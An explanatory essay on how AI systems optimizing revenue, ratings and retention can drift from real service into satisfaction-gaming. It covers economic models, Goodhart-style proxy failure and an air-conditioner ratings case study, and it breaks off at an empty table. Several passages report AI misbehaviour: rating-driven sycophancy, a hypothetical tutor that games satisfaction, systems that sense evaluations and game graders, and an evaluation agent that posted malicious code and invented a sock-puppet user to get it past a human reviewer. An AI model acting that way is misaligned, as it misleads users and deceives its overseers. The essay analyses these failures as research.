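# Telling genuine service from satisfaction-gaming when AI systems optimize market feedback

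## What revenue, ratings and retention record

Market feedback is what sellers learn from what buyers and users do or say. Much of it comes as revenue (the money people pay), ratings (the stars, thumbs or survey scores they give) and retention (the share who stay or come back over a stated period). Firms have long used these numbers to guide decisions, and AI developers now use some of them to train and adjust their products. A seller can raise all three by doing people good or by managing what people perceive, and the numbers may look the same either way.

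Two imaginary tutoring assistants teach fractions to eleven-year-olds. Each costs $20 a month, averages 4.7 stars and keeps 80% of its subscribers from one term to the next. Assistant A sets problems slightly too hard for the pupil, lets her get some wrong, and repeats the same kind of problem two weeks later to check whether she can still solve it. Assistant B gives a hint whenever she hesitates, so she nearly always gets the right answer. It then praises her and sends her parents a chart of correct answers that only goes up. Only A's pupils could do a page of fractions without the assistant, but nobody tests them that way, so the two assistants have the same sales, ratings and renewals.

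### Service, gaming and the informed customer

A provides genuine service, which means it earns its feedback by leaving people better off than they would otherwise be, as they would judge if they knew what the assistant had done. B engages in satisfaction-gaming, which means raising feedback by changing what people perceive, remember or feel able to do, without a matching benefit. The test is whether the pupil and her parents would still approve if they knew exactly what happened in the lessons and what the alternative (the other assistant, a workbook or no tutor at all) would have brought. The test does not depend on motive. B might come from a cynical company, from a team that sincerely believes in hints, or from software that tried a thousand lesson formats and kept the ones that sold.

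People dispute this definition, with some reason. Some customers want flattery and would go on wanting it after full disclosure. Someone who pays a chatbot to admire her poems, and knows that it admires everybody's, passes the test, though a critic who thinks there is more to a good life than getting what one approves of will say she is worse off anyway. (If what she wants is to *believe* the poems are good, disclosure destroys the product, and the test comes out the other way.)

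The definition is harder to apply when the service itself has changed a person's tastes. After a year of watching short videos, someone may approve of them, even though they would have rejected that outcome when they first opened the app. The same could be true of a year with a good music teacher. Considering both the earlier and the later judgment helps when they agree, but when they disagree, the definition gives no neutral way to choose between them. It also leaves out third parties. An assistant that writes a pupil's coursework may delight a fully informed pupil while putting her classmates at a disadvantage, so harm to others must be assessed separately.

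B doesn't sit near any of these edges, though. The parents were paying for their daughter to learn fractions.

### Revenue

Revenue comes from purchases, which buyers often make before using the product. A sale shows that the buyer believed at the time that the product was worth at least its price. Suppose she expects a benefit *b*, would actually get a benefit *v*, and faces a price *p*. She buys when *b* ≥ *p*, and she loses when *v* < *p* ≤ *b*. A seller can sell more by raising *v*, provided *b* rises too, or by raising *b* directly.

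Economists call evidence from choices revealed preference, and evidence from what people say they want stated preference. Revealed preference is often considered stronger evidence because buyers spend their own money, but we can infer a preference from a choice only if we also know the chooser's beliefs and options. Parents who buy B because they believe it teaches well reveal that they want their child to learn.

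Revenue figures leave out people who looked at the product but didn't buy it, and people who use it while someone else pays, which in tutoring includes nearly all pupils. A boast in an advertisement, a fee that appears only on the last screen, or a free trial that quietly turns into a subscription can also raise revenue without benefiting customers. The last two are dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they would not make if informed and unhindered.

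### Ratings

Ratings come only from users who are asked for one and choose to answer. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied AI overviews, the generated summaries shown above ordinary search results, using a pop-up under the summary that asked users to score their satisfaction from one to five. This produced 6,589 scored queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. Users who ignored the pop-up left no score. Those who answered did so while still looking at the page, too soon to have acted on the summary and found out that it was wrong.

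Many people never notice a request for feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products and features that ask for feedback, including ChatGPT, Gemini and several eBay tools. They found feedback controls that were hard to discover, confusingly worded and of little evident value to users. (Two of the four researchers work at eBay, which collaborated on the study.) They also point out that a thumbs-up alone doesn't show which part of an answer a person liked, and they cite a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which average scores hid the preferences of minority groups.

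A seller can raise its ratings by asking for reviews when customers are happy, or by sending angry customers to a support form and contented ones to the review page. An AI assistant can do it through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy is a more serious problem when ratings are used in training, because reinforcement learning from feedback makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high score from people, or from a second model that predicts their judgements. Commonly, the model writes several answers and human raters choose the one they prefer.

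In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT overly sycophantic. According to Frik and colleagues, the company named an additional reward signal, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one contributing factor. The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that they can influence a model's behaviour.

### Retention

In a shop, retention means that a customer comes back, but in a subscription it mostly means that nobody cancelled and the next payment went through. Retention is the slowest of these signals, which is a great advantage because it can reflect information that emerges too late for a star rating given at the end of a lesson. Over a school year, parents see exam results and talk to teachers, and B's renewals may start to fall.

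Retention reflects more than the quality of the product. People also stay out of habit, because the cancel button is hard to find, because years of saved work won't move to a rival (lock-in), or because they have come to depend on the product. B's pupils have reason to renew because they can't do fractions without it. A pupil who has mastered fractions with A may leave, and her departure lowers retention just as a dissatisfied customer's would. A service meant to make itself unnecessary can therefore lower its own retention by doing its job well.

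Engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, time spent, replies and shares, can be measured sooner than retention but is just as mixed a signal. Search engineers have traditionally taken more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign that the user found it useful. Wang and colleagues observe that when an AI overview appears above the results, the same 30 seconds may mean that the overview failed and the user had to read the page, or that it interested her enough to read further. They use a language model to interpret each click and pause in context and then predict the user's satisfaction score. This method beat the ones they compared it with on both of their datasets, but they treat the satisfaction score as the gold standard, so even a perfect predictor of it would rate assistants A and B the same.

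### What a buyer can check

How much this matters depends on the product. Economists distinguish between search goods, experience goods and credence goods. A buyer can inspect the quality of a search good, such as a chair or a bunch of grapes, before paying. She learns the quality of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by using it. With a credence good, she can't judge its quality or whether she needed it even afterwards. Many car repairs and medical treatments are credence goods. After a repair, for example, the car runs, but the driver never finds out whether it needed the new part.

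For a search good, even the first sale is evidence of quality. For an experience good, the evidence comes later, from ratings and repeat purchases. For a credence good, sales, ratings and repeat purchases can all stay high indefinitely while the customer gets little or nothing. Real products mix these types, and people have disagreed even about whether buyers can tell how well a portable air conditioner cools. A tutor's patience and speed are experience qualities, but whether the child has learned is closer to a credence quality, at least until the child takes a test.

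### Why the question arises in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Developers can rarely specify such a goal directly, so they optimize a proxy, a measurable substitute for it. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once somebody optimizes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric that is useful for improving a system until people optimize it so heavily that further optimization is useless or harmful. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting power-ups for reward and never finished the race.

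*What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, extended this worry from games to the whole economy. In its first example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep what works. It is harder to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows which attempt succeeded. Trial and error works for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, while other goals require understanding what one is doing and why it should turn out well. The essay contrasts reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty with increasing their knowledge, and improving their reported life satisfaction with helping them live well. Assistant B has, in effect, learned to pursue the easier goal in each pair.

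Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, Christiano argues, and machine learning widens the gap by searching through far more strategies. Profit is a fair proxy for value to consumers at first, but he expects that under enough optimization, pursuing it will mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." For a while people can notice the failures, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses. Eventually that work becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning and needs its own trial and error, against another measurable target.

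In a comment on the essay, Tobias Baumann questioned why AI would make this problem worse. He wrote that organisations already constantly optimize what is easy to measure, that societies usually keep the damage within some bounds, and that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning largely refers to a few techniques of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works," and so has a comparative advantage on measurable goals. He agreed that this is not a necessary feature of AI. His reply explains why present methods would favour the proxy, but it doesn't show that the checks Baumann had in mind will fall behind. The essay supports that claim with an argument about growing complexity rather than with data.

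The economist Robin Hanson (2019) objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the fear does not match what economists have found in studying agents who serve their employers badly. His closing example, quoted in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, is a rich twelve-year-old who hires people to manage a fortune. He argues it is "far from obvious" that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable agent. That seems right if the child can eventually see how the fortune is doing, but it is much less clear if the agents also write the only accounts the child reads. Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the economic work in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and concluded that it does not transfer easily to AI, partly because its models rarely feature agents more intelligent than the people they serve.

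History is also somewhat reassuring, because people do notice when an optimizer solves the wrong problem, and they stop using it. Grue_Slinky (2019), in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, recalls that George Dantzig, who invented a powerful optimization method in the late 1940s, used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he went back to eating sensibly. But the diet's faults, like those of a search good, were obvious on inspection, whereas B's lessons look fine on inspection and feel fine in use.

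Christiano returned to the theme in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He had by then helped invent the rating-based training described above and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that both men called this training a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it gives systems an incentive to score highly rather than teaching them to help, and systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code, then set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request to get it past the human maintainer. This happened in an evaluation, not a market, but sellers who post fake reviews also invent satisfied users.

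In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the week after the lectures, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano as expecting better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but giving no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told the Toronto audience that systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. The 2019 essay had already warned that rewarding systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy, and that whoever checks a system needs to know something it does not.

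## Models of when feedback tracks benefit

The example assumed that the two tutoring assistants had identical feedback. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how such a match can arise when every provider does whatever raises its score.

### One score, several explanations

A provider chooses how much real benefit to deliver, *b*, and how much perception management to do, *m*, which could mean flattery or a progress chart that only rises. Its score is *b* + *g*·*m*, where *g* is what each unit of perception management adds. Both activities cost effort, so the provider maximizes

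*b* + *g*·*m* − *b*²/2 − *m*²/(2*k*)

where *k* is its skill at managing perceptions. An extra unit of *b* adds 1 to the score at an extra cost of *b*, so the provider stops at *b* = 1. An extra unit of *m* adds *g* at an extra cost of *m*/*k*, so it stops at *m* = *g*·*k*. Users end up with *b* − *h*·*m*, where *h* is the harm from each unit of perception management. With *g* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.25:

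| Provider | Real benefit | Perception management | Score | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill (*k* = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| High skill (*k* = 16) | 1 | 8 | 5 | −1 |
| Honest and more competent | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Raising the skill from 1 to 16 quadruples the score but leaves the real benefit unchanged, and users end up worse off than if they had never used the provider. The honest provider delivers more benefit and doesn't manage perceptions, yet it gets the same score as the low-skill provider, 1.25, so someone who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

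Whether a higher score indicates higher welfare depends on why providers differ. Scores and welfare rise together when honest providers differ in competence, but scores rise as welfare falls when equally competent providers differ in *k*. So even if a survey correctly finds that ratings and quality go together in today's market, that finding may not hold in one where AI has raised everyone's *k*.

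Competition can reduce the problem. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses the same kind of quadratic cost to model two producers competing for the top place in a recommender's ranking. Both put the same effort into manipulation, so their efforts cancel out and the user sees the ranking she would have seen anyway. Only the producers lose, because their effort is wasted. But the model assumes that manipulation is equally difficult for both producers and doesn't change the value of the content. Neither assumption holds in the table above, where one provider is sixteen times as skilled as another and the manipulation itself does harm.

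The example is also too optimistic in that perception management doesn't interfere with real benefit. Usually the two compete for the same staff or lesson time. If the provider also bears a cost of *b*·*m*/4, raising *k* from 1 to 8 increases the score from about 1.07 to 2 but reduces real benefit from 0.93 to zero.

Economists call this the multitask problem, after *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). A principal (say, an employer) hires an agent to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the agent's effort, tying pay closely to the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores has less reason to spend time encouraging curiosity or teaching good manners. The principal may therefore do better with weaker incentives, and Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why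 employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

An AI developer can follow that advice by giving user ratings less weight in training, but a firm that depends on sales can't discount market feedback this way, because its sales are both the feedback and its income.

### When maximizing a proxy does harm

The multitask result concerns effort, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general model, without an employer, of what happens to everything a proxy leaves out. It describes the world as a list of features, such as how much a pupil practises and how much she can do unaided. The proxy depends on only some of these features, though all of them affect true utility. Resources are limited, so having more of one feature eventually means having less of another, and each feature has a lowest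 possible level. As an optimizer approaches the highest attainable proxy value, it pushes every omitted feature down to its lowest level, because it can raise the proxy further as long as there is some of an omitted feature left to trade away.

That doesn't yet show that people end up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness, which roughly means that nobody can trade one feature for another forever while staying within budget and keeping true utility above a given level. Under that condition, if a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level.

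The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is the wrong one. In his example, true utility is the sum of two features, happiness and beauty. The best attainable mix has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64, while maximizing happiness alone yields 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a clear loss for somebody who started with 3 of each (from 6 to 4.25) but a small gain for somebody who started with 2 of each (from 4 to 4.25), even though compactness holds in both cases. Neth argues that the condition is too weak, because the theorem only establishes what would happen if the features the proxy omits could fall far enough. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, and proxies can plainly fail for those functions too.

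He proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal balance* holds when every best attainable state leaves at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best state. *Actual balance*, which is stronger, holds when some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today and any state in which it fell to that minimum would be worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Tutoring seems to fit actual balance, because most pupils can do some arithmetic unaided, and a service that left them unable to do any would be worse than no service, however good their progress charts looked.

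These results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm arrives. A proxy can help for years first. Neth considers the obvious remedy of optimizing until things get worse and then stopping. This doesn't require measuring true utility, but it does require knowing whether it is rising or falling. Parents who see only B's chart won't notice the change, though a government may.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any degree of misspecification, however small, some proxy is catastrophic. The proof constructs a rather unnatural proxy, though, and the paper predicts that the most natural ones will be well aligned if they meet a strong enough condition. However, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a quite ordinary mistake with severe results. An agent can wait at an intermediate state or go on to the real goal, which gives a large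 reward, *M*, but is followed by a long spell without reward. If the designer mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of only *M*/20, an agent that maximizes its average reward stays there forever. This mistake is easy to make with retention, because a customer's return is usually a step towards helping someone but is easy to count as a success in itself.

### What time spent reveals

In the models so far, providers cause the gap between feedback and benefit. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) instead model a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a thoughtful side, system 2, whose judgment counts as the user's real interest. They compare the platform to a party host who refills the bowl of crisps because the guests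 keep eating them.

A session goes like this:

1. The user sees a stream of items. Each is worth *v* to system 2 on average, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere.
2. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it. It therefore wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.
3. With probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1, and the user takes the next one without deciding to. The paper calls *p* "moreishness".
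4. System 2 foresees all this and visits the platform only if it expects to come out ahead.

The expected session length is 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*), and the expected utility is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*). The second term in each formula covers the items consumed after system 2 would have stopped, which lengthen the session but reduce utility.

With *W* = 1, *v* = 3, *q* = 0.5 and no moreishness (*p* = 0), the user consumes 2 items on average and gains 4 units of utility. At *p* = 0.5 she consumes 3 items and gains 3. At *p* = 0.8 she consumes 6 and gains nothing. If *p* goes any higher, she stops coming. A platform that made its content steadily more moreish would see session length triple and then drop to zero, a drop Kleinberg and colleagues liken to users quitting "cold turkey". Before the drop, the platform's data look just like those of a platform improving its content,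 because a rise in *q* also lengthens sessions.

Moreishness isn't always bad. If more gripping items are also more valuable, engagement and utility rise together for a while before they separate.

Engagement and utility can also diverge without impulse. For example, when *p* is zero, short, excellent repair videos with *v* = 4 and *q* = 0.5 give an average of 2 items watched and a utility of 6, while a padded series with *v* = 1.2 and *q* = 0.9 gives an average of 10 items and a utility of 2. The viewer of the series chooses every episode sensibly, since each is worth slightly more than her time, but she needs more of them to get what she came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can fail to be the best only if it is more moreish or if it holds people's interest longer while giving less value per item. When nothing is very moreish and all items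 are worth about the same, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds a gap between engagement and utility in a different model whose users also choose rationally. A recommender offers two items at a time. Popular items please everyone moderately, while niche items delight a few people and don't appeal to the rest. Engagement measures only whether the user picks something, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Users shown two popular items pick one about 84% of the time, so the platform has little engagement to gain by learning who would love the niche items. If the platform values each period at 99% of the one before, a policy that at first shows one item of each kind and then adapts loses 0.12% of engagement and raises utility by 53.4%. A platform that values only the current period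 would lose 10.6% of engagement for a 29.3% gain in utility. The utility gains are so large partly because the model assumes that the few people who like niche items get enormous value from them.

### What ratings and return visits reveal

Asking people should help, since they usually reflect more when they judge something than when they choose it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an enrichment value and a temptation value, and let both influence choices and ratings. They assume that ratings put more weight on enrichment than choices do. (One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix in the days of posted DVDs, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.)

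Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a thriller scores 4 and 9. A viewer who gives enrichment 40% of the weight and temptation the rest when choosing what to watch will pick the thriller, by 7.0 to 4.4. If she gives enrichment 70% when rating, she rates the documentary higher, by 6.2 to 5.5. But if she gives it only 50%, she still rates the thriller higher, by 6.5 to 5. So ratings can give enrichment more weight than clicks do and still put the less enriching item first.

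Another approach is to infer a user's utility from the probability that she returns. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proposed this because they reasoned that an impulsive pull soon fades, while a real benefit gives people a reason to come back later. This makes sense in the two-system model, because system 2 decides whether to visit at all. But that decision shows only whether a visit is worth making, not how much the user gains from it. The user at *p* = 0.5, who gains 3, and the user at *p* = 0.8, who gains zero, both keep coming. The share who return is more informative in a large and varied population, because some people will be close to giving up.

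The inference requires impulse and benefit to work on different timescales, but habit and lock-in can outlast both. The chance of a return depends on the expected benefit plus the force of habit plus the difficulty of leaving, minus the appeal of the alternatives, and the return rate measures only the total. If habit and lock-in are the same in two versions of a product, they cancel out when a developer compares the versions, and the difference in return rates reflects expected benefit. They don't cancel out when one version creates the dependence, as B does with its hints. The comparison also fails when the service itself has created the user's tastes, since a return reflects only the later taste.

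A fall in return visits is also ambiguous. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user's rate of visits rises while the utility of what she sees exceeds a natural rate of decay, and falls otherwise. With this rule alone, well-served users' visit rates would grow without limit, so the model adds an interest level that falls with use. A user may then return less because use has lowered her interest, even though the recommendations are as good as before.

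Departures also distort the ratings of those who remain. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, work through the numbers. Take 100 active users, of whom 60 are satisfied. If dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, 12 of the 40 are missing when the next survey goes out. Sixty of the remaining 88 are satisfied, which is 68%. Satisfaction seems to have risen by eight points, although nobody's experience has improved. (The calculation assumes that ordinary comings and goings balance out.)

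The 30-point difference is hypothetical. The researchers, who worked at Apple, also measured what happened after single replies from a real assistant, in a sample of about 14,000 users. An unhelpful reply lowered the chance of another request by at most 3.2 points, about a day later, and the effect was no longer significant after roughly a week. With 3.2 points instead of 30, the same formula turns 60% into just under 61%. But one bad reply matters much less than general dissatisfaction, and people also adapt to an assistant. New users at first made more complex and unusual requests, which were nearly three times as likely to get an unhelpful reply. Some gave up, and others learned to ask for what worked, which can raise the assistant's success rate even if the assistant doesn't change.

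### Bad news that comes late

Ratings and returns both depend on users finding out how good a product is. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) study what happens when a platform can predict how long that will take. Products in their model are either good, and never produce bad news, or bad, and produce it at a steady rate while the customer uses them. The exception is a bad product that is "glossy", meaning that an attractive appearance or a delayed cost temporarily hides the bad news. The gloss wears off at a random time, with rate ρ.

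The customer knows that some bad products are glossy, and she correctly updates her beliefs as the weeks pass without bad news. The platform offers her one product at a time and charges exactly what she believes it is worth. Before AI, the platform knows no more than she does. After AI, it can tell which products are glossy for her because it has seen how similar customers behaved, and her only mistake is not realizing this.

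When gloss wears off quickly, the platform's knowledge helps the customer. A glossy product is certain to be bad and will soon disappoint her, so the platform steers her away from it to protect its future sales. When gloss lasts, the platform steers her towards glossy products, because her confidence grows with each uneventful week and she will pay more. The platform's profits rise in both cases. With long-lasting gloss, adding products to the catalogue can make her even worse off, since the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

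The model contains no ratings, but its formulas suggest how far to trust early ratings. Suppose a bad product produces bad news about once a week after its gloss wears off. If gloss lasts half a week on average, only about 4% of glossy bad products will have escaped bad news after four weeks, compared with 86% if it lasts twenty weeks. Even with honest reviewers, reviews written in the first month would identify nearly all the bad products where gloss is brief but miss most of them where it lasts. For a tutoring service, the gloss may last until the first proper exam.

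Much depends on the customer's one mistake. If she understood what the platform knew, she could treat any departure from the product she thinks best as a sign of manipulation, which would stop the platform from using its knowledge at all. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people will learn this in time. They also model a single platform, so the customer cannot switch to a rival.

### When feedback disciplines sellers

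Repeated dealing gives sellers a reason to be honest if customers discover cheating quickly and are free to leave. Suppose an honest seller earns a steady profit, and cheating doubles it until customers find out and leave for good. If the seller values each period's profit at 90% of the previous period's, cheating is more profitable than honesty only when discovery takes seven periods or more. But if more than 44% of customers are locked in, cheating is more profitable even when everybody finds out after one period. Repeated dealing doesn't deter cheating on credence goods, because customers can't judge their quality even after buying them.

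Buyers who can judge quality on the spot may protect those who can't. Suppose a service sells for $20 and costs $10 to do well or $6 to do badly. Doing it well earns $10 from every customer, while doing it badly earns $14 but only from customers who can't tell the difference. Once 29% of buyers can tell, good work is more profitable, and the other 71% benefit too. This protection assumes that the seller treats everyone alike. A seller who can recognize the informed buyers can serve them well and give everyone else the $6 version, and personalization makes this sorting easier. Acemoglu and colleagues list a platform with both sophisticated and naive users among the questions they leave for later work.

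Users can also try to change what an algorithm recommends by refusing what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this. The user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, her system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold her longest. If a tempting item holds her for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for five, she must refuse the tempting item more than half the time before the algorithm gains by recommending the other. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The rest adapt to the algorithm. A small deliberate signal, such as an extra click that brings no other reward, greatly reduces how far ahead users must look. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy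 chatbot whose affirming replies prolong the conversation but delay real progress.

### A simulated market for AI models

These mechanisms interact in a real market, and formulas for them soon become unmanageable. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation instead. Six AI providers compete for 51 consumer segments over 40 rounds. The simulation also includes funders, a regulator and the news media. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the providers, funders and regulator; in others, fixed rules determine them. Each provider has six capabilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent.

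The published scores come from 13 benchmarks (standard tests) rather than from users. Scores influence which provider a consumer segment adopts, but the segment's satisfaction depends on the provider's true capabilities, weighted by the segment's needs. The researchers measure the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it matches best. Together, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do. Providers gradually learn what raises their scores and invest accordingly. Gaps then open on many of the benchmarks, even if no provider intends to deceive. Some scores overstate consumers' satisfaction and others understate it. However, the researchers chose both the benchmarks' weights and the consumers' weights, so some divergence was there from the start.

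Keeping the test questions secret is a common remedy. In the language-model runs, moving from fully public to fully private tests shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical test mostly rewards knowledge. In the simulation, its private version shifts some of the credit to reasoning, where providers had already invested heavily, so scores rose but consumers were no better served. Where the gap widens depends on the weights in the private tests, which the researchers also set by hand, and on whose satisfaction counts. Counting only the consumers who care most about safety changed the result on four of the 13 benchmarks. The researchers present these findings as a source of hypotheses, not as predictions about any real market.

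## Ratings compared with independent tests of quality

The most direct way to find out whether buyers notice a product's quality is to measure that quality separately and compare the result with the product's ratings. Researchers have done this for household products, doctors and university courses. A group of AI researchers and hobbyists also did it, at length, for one portable air conditioner.

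### A 4.7-star air conditioner

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth searched Amazon for an air conditioner and sorted the results by customer rating. Near the top was a single-hose portable unit with 4.7 stars. A single-hose unit takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window. Hot outdoor air then leaks into the house through gaps to replace the air blown out. A two-hose unit mostly avoids this because it takes in outdoor air to carry the heat and blows that air back outside.

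Only 4 of the unit's 104 reviews gave it one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the leak. He concluded that markets fix only the faults that buyers notice and can trace to the right cause. More time doesn't help, since an owner who missed the problem last summer has no particular reason to spot it this summer. With regulation, the regulator has to notice the fault instead of the buyer. Wentworth expected the same problem with AI, where gradual progress would give people time to repair only the failures they could see.

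Paul Christiano replied that the loss was real but nearer 25 to 30%. Each unit of exhaust removes heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room, and each unit of air that leaks in brings heat back in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is. The share of the cooling lost is therefore

(outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

If the room is at 80°F, the outdoor air at 90°F and the exhaust at 120°F, the unit loses 10/40, or a quarter, of its cooling.

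Others pointed out that the fault was hardly a secret. Shops sold two-hose models, and the review site Wirecutter had tested a machine that converts from one hose to two. It found two hoses slightly better, though not by enough to matter. (Wentworth's side answered that some of Wirecutter's thermometers stood only three to six feet from the machine, where a leak into the rest of the house wouldn't show.)

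One owner in the discussion read reviews by Costco customers, bought a one-hose unit in a hot summer and set up fans to push the cool air into other rooms. The cool air never reached them, and the owner only later worked out why. Another owner knew about the leak but bought a one-hose unit anyway, because it was cheaper, was available during the heat and had only one hose to reconnect each day. The second purchase passes the test of whether an informed customer would approve, but the first probably doesn't.

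### How the official rating counts the leak

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2016), a rule on testing portable air conditioners, started from an industry test that measured cooling at the machine and ignored air leaking into the room. The department's own tests showed that net cooling was generally much lower, mainly because of that air. The rule therefore calculates the heat the air brings in and subtracts it from the measured cooling.

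The size of the subtraction depends on the weather one assumes. The rule sets the indoor temperature at 80°F and works out the unit's capacity twice, with the outdoors at 95°F and at 83°F. It then combines the results:

official capacity = 0.2 × capacity at 95°F + 0.8 × capacity at 83°F

So four-fifths of the weight falls on a day only three degrees warmer than the room, and the average gap between outdoors and indoors is 5.4°F. Outdoor air also carries moisture that the machine has to condense. By the rule's figures for the 95°F day, each pound of outdoor air brings in about 3.8 Btu (the American unit of heat) as warmth and another 3.1 Btu as moisture.

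Manufacturers opposed the subtraction, arguing that houses differ too much for any standard figure. De'Longhi, which makes one-hose units, warned that it could drive those units off the market. When the Department of Energy went ahead, the manufacturers asked for weights of 98% on the mild day and 2% on the hot one. Electric utilities and efficiency groups wanted to count only the hot day, because they expected people to run these machines when it was hottest. The department calculated its own weights from hourly weather records in 44 states, assigning hours between 80 and 89°F to the mild test and hotter hours to the hot test.

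Christiano put the resulting official penalty for having one hose at about 15%. He thought the assumed weather was too kind to one-hose machines and said that a more realistic temperature gap of 10°F would bring the loss back to his estimate of 25 or 30%. Wentworth thought the rating was absurd and took it as another example of his point. But the example is awkward for him, because the regulator had noticed the fault, measured it and included it in the official number. The regulator didn't make that number match the conditions buyers care about, or make sure buyers saw it. One participant found that most of the top-ranked Amazon listings still didn't use the updated measure. The headline and official figures can differ widely. Christiano cited a one-hose unit with a headline capacity of 13,000 Btu per hour and an official one of 8,000, though a two-hose unit's capacity also fell, from 14,000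 to 9,500.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) has since adopted a test that it describes as more representative, but manufacturers don't have to use the test until new efficiency standards based on it take effect.

### The experiment

Wentworth owned a one-hose unit with two separate air intakes, so he could add a second hose made of cardboard and test the same machine both ways. *Preregistration* (johnswentworth, 2022) set out his plan in advance. He would measure how far the room's average temperature fell below the outdoor temperature. He gave about an 80% chance that two hoses would beat one by at least 50%, and his median guess was 100%. Christiano predicted 33 to 43%, which follows from his original estimate that one hose loses 25 to 30% of the cooling, since recovering that loss would increase the remaining cooling by 33 to 43%.

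Both were wrong. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that the second hose improved the result by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. The reason became fairly clear when Wentworth switched the machine off. It was 82°F outside by then, and the room stayed 13.1°F cooler. Either it was warming up very slowly or cooler neighbouring rooms were keeping it cool. In both cases, much of the temperature difference he had planned to measure didn't come from the air conditioner.

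He then dropped his preregistered measure and compared the room's temperature with the machine on and off. With the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about the factor of two he had expected. A commenter objected that Wentworth had measured the temperature with the machine off in the evening, when it was cooler outside, and that ignoring this exaggerates the second hose's advantage. Subtracting the 13.1°F from each of the original differences gives an improvement of roughly 60% on high fan and 30% on low. Wentworth accepted the criticism.

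| Measure of cooling | One hose | Two hoses | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
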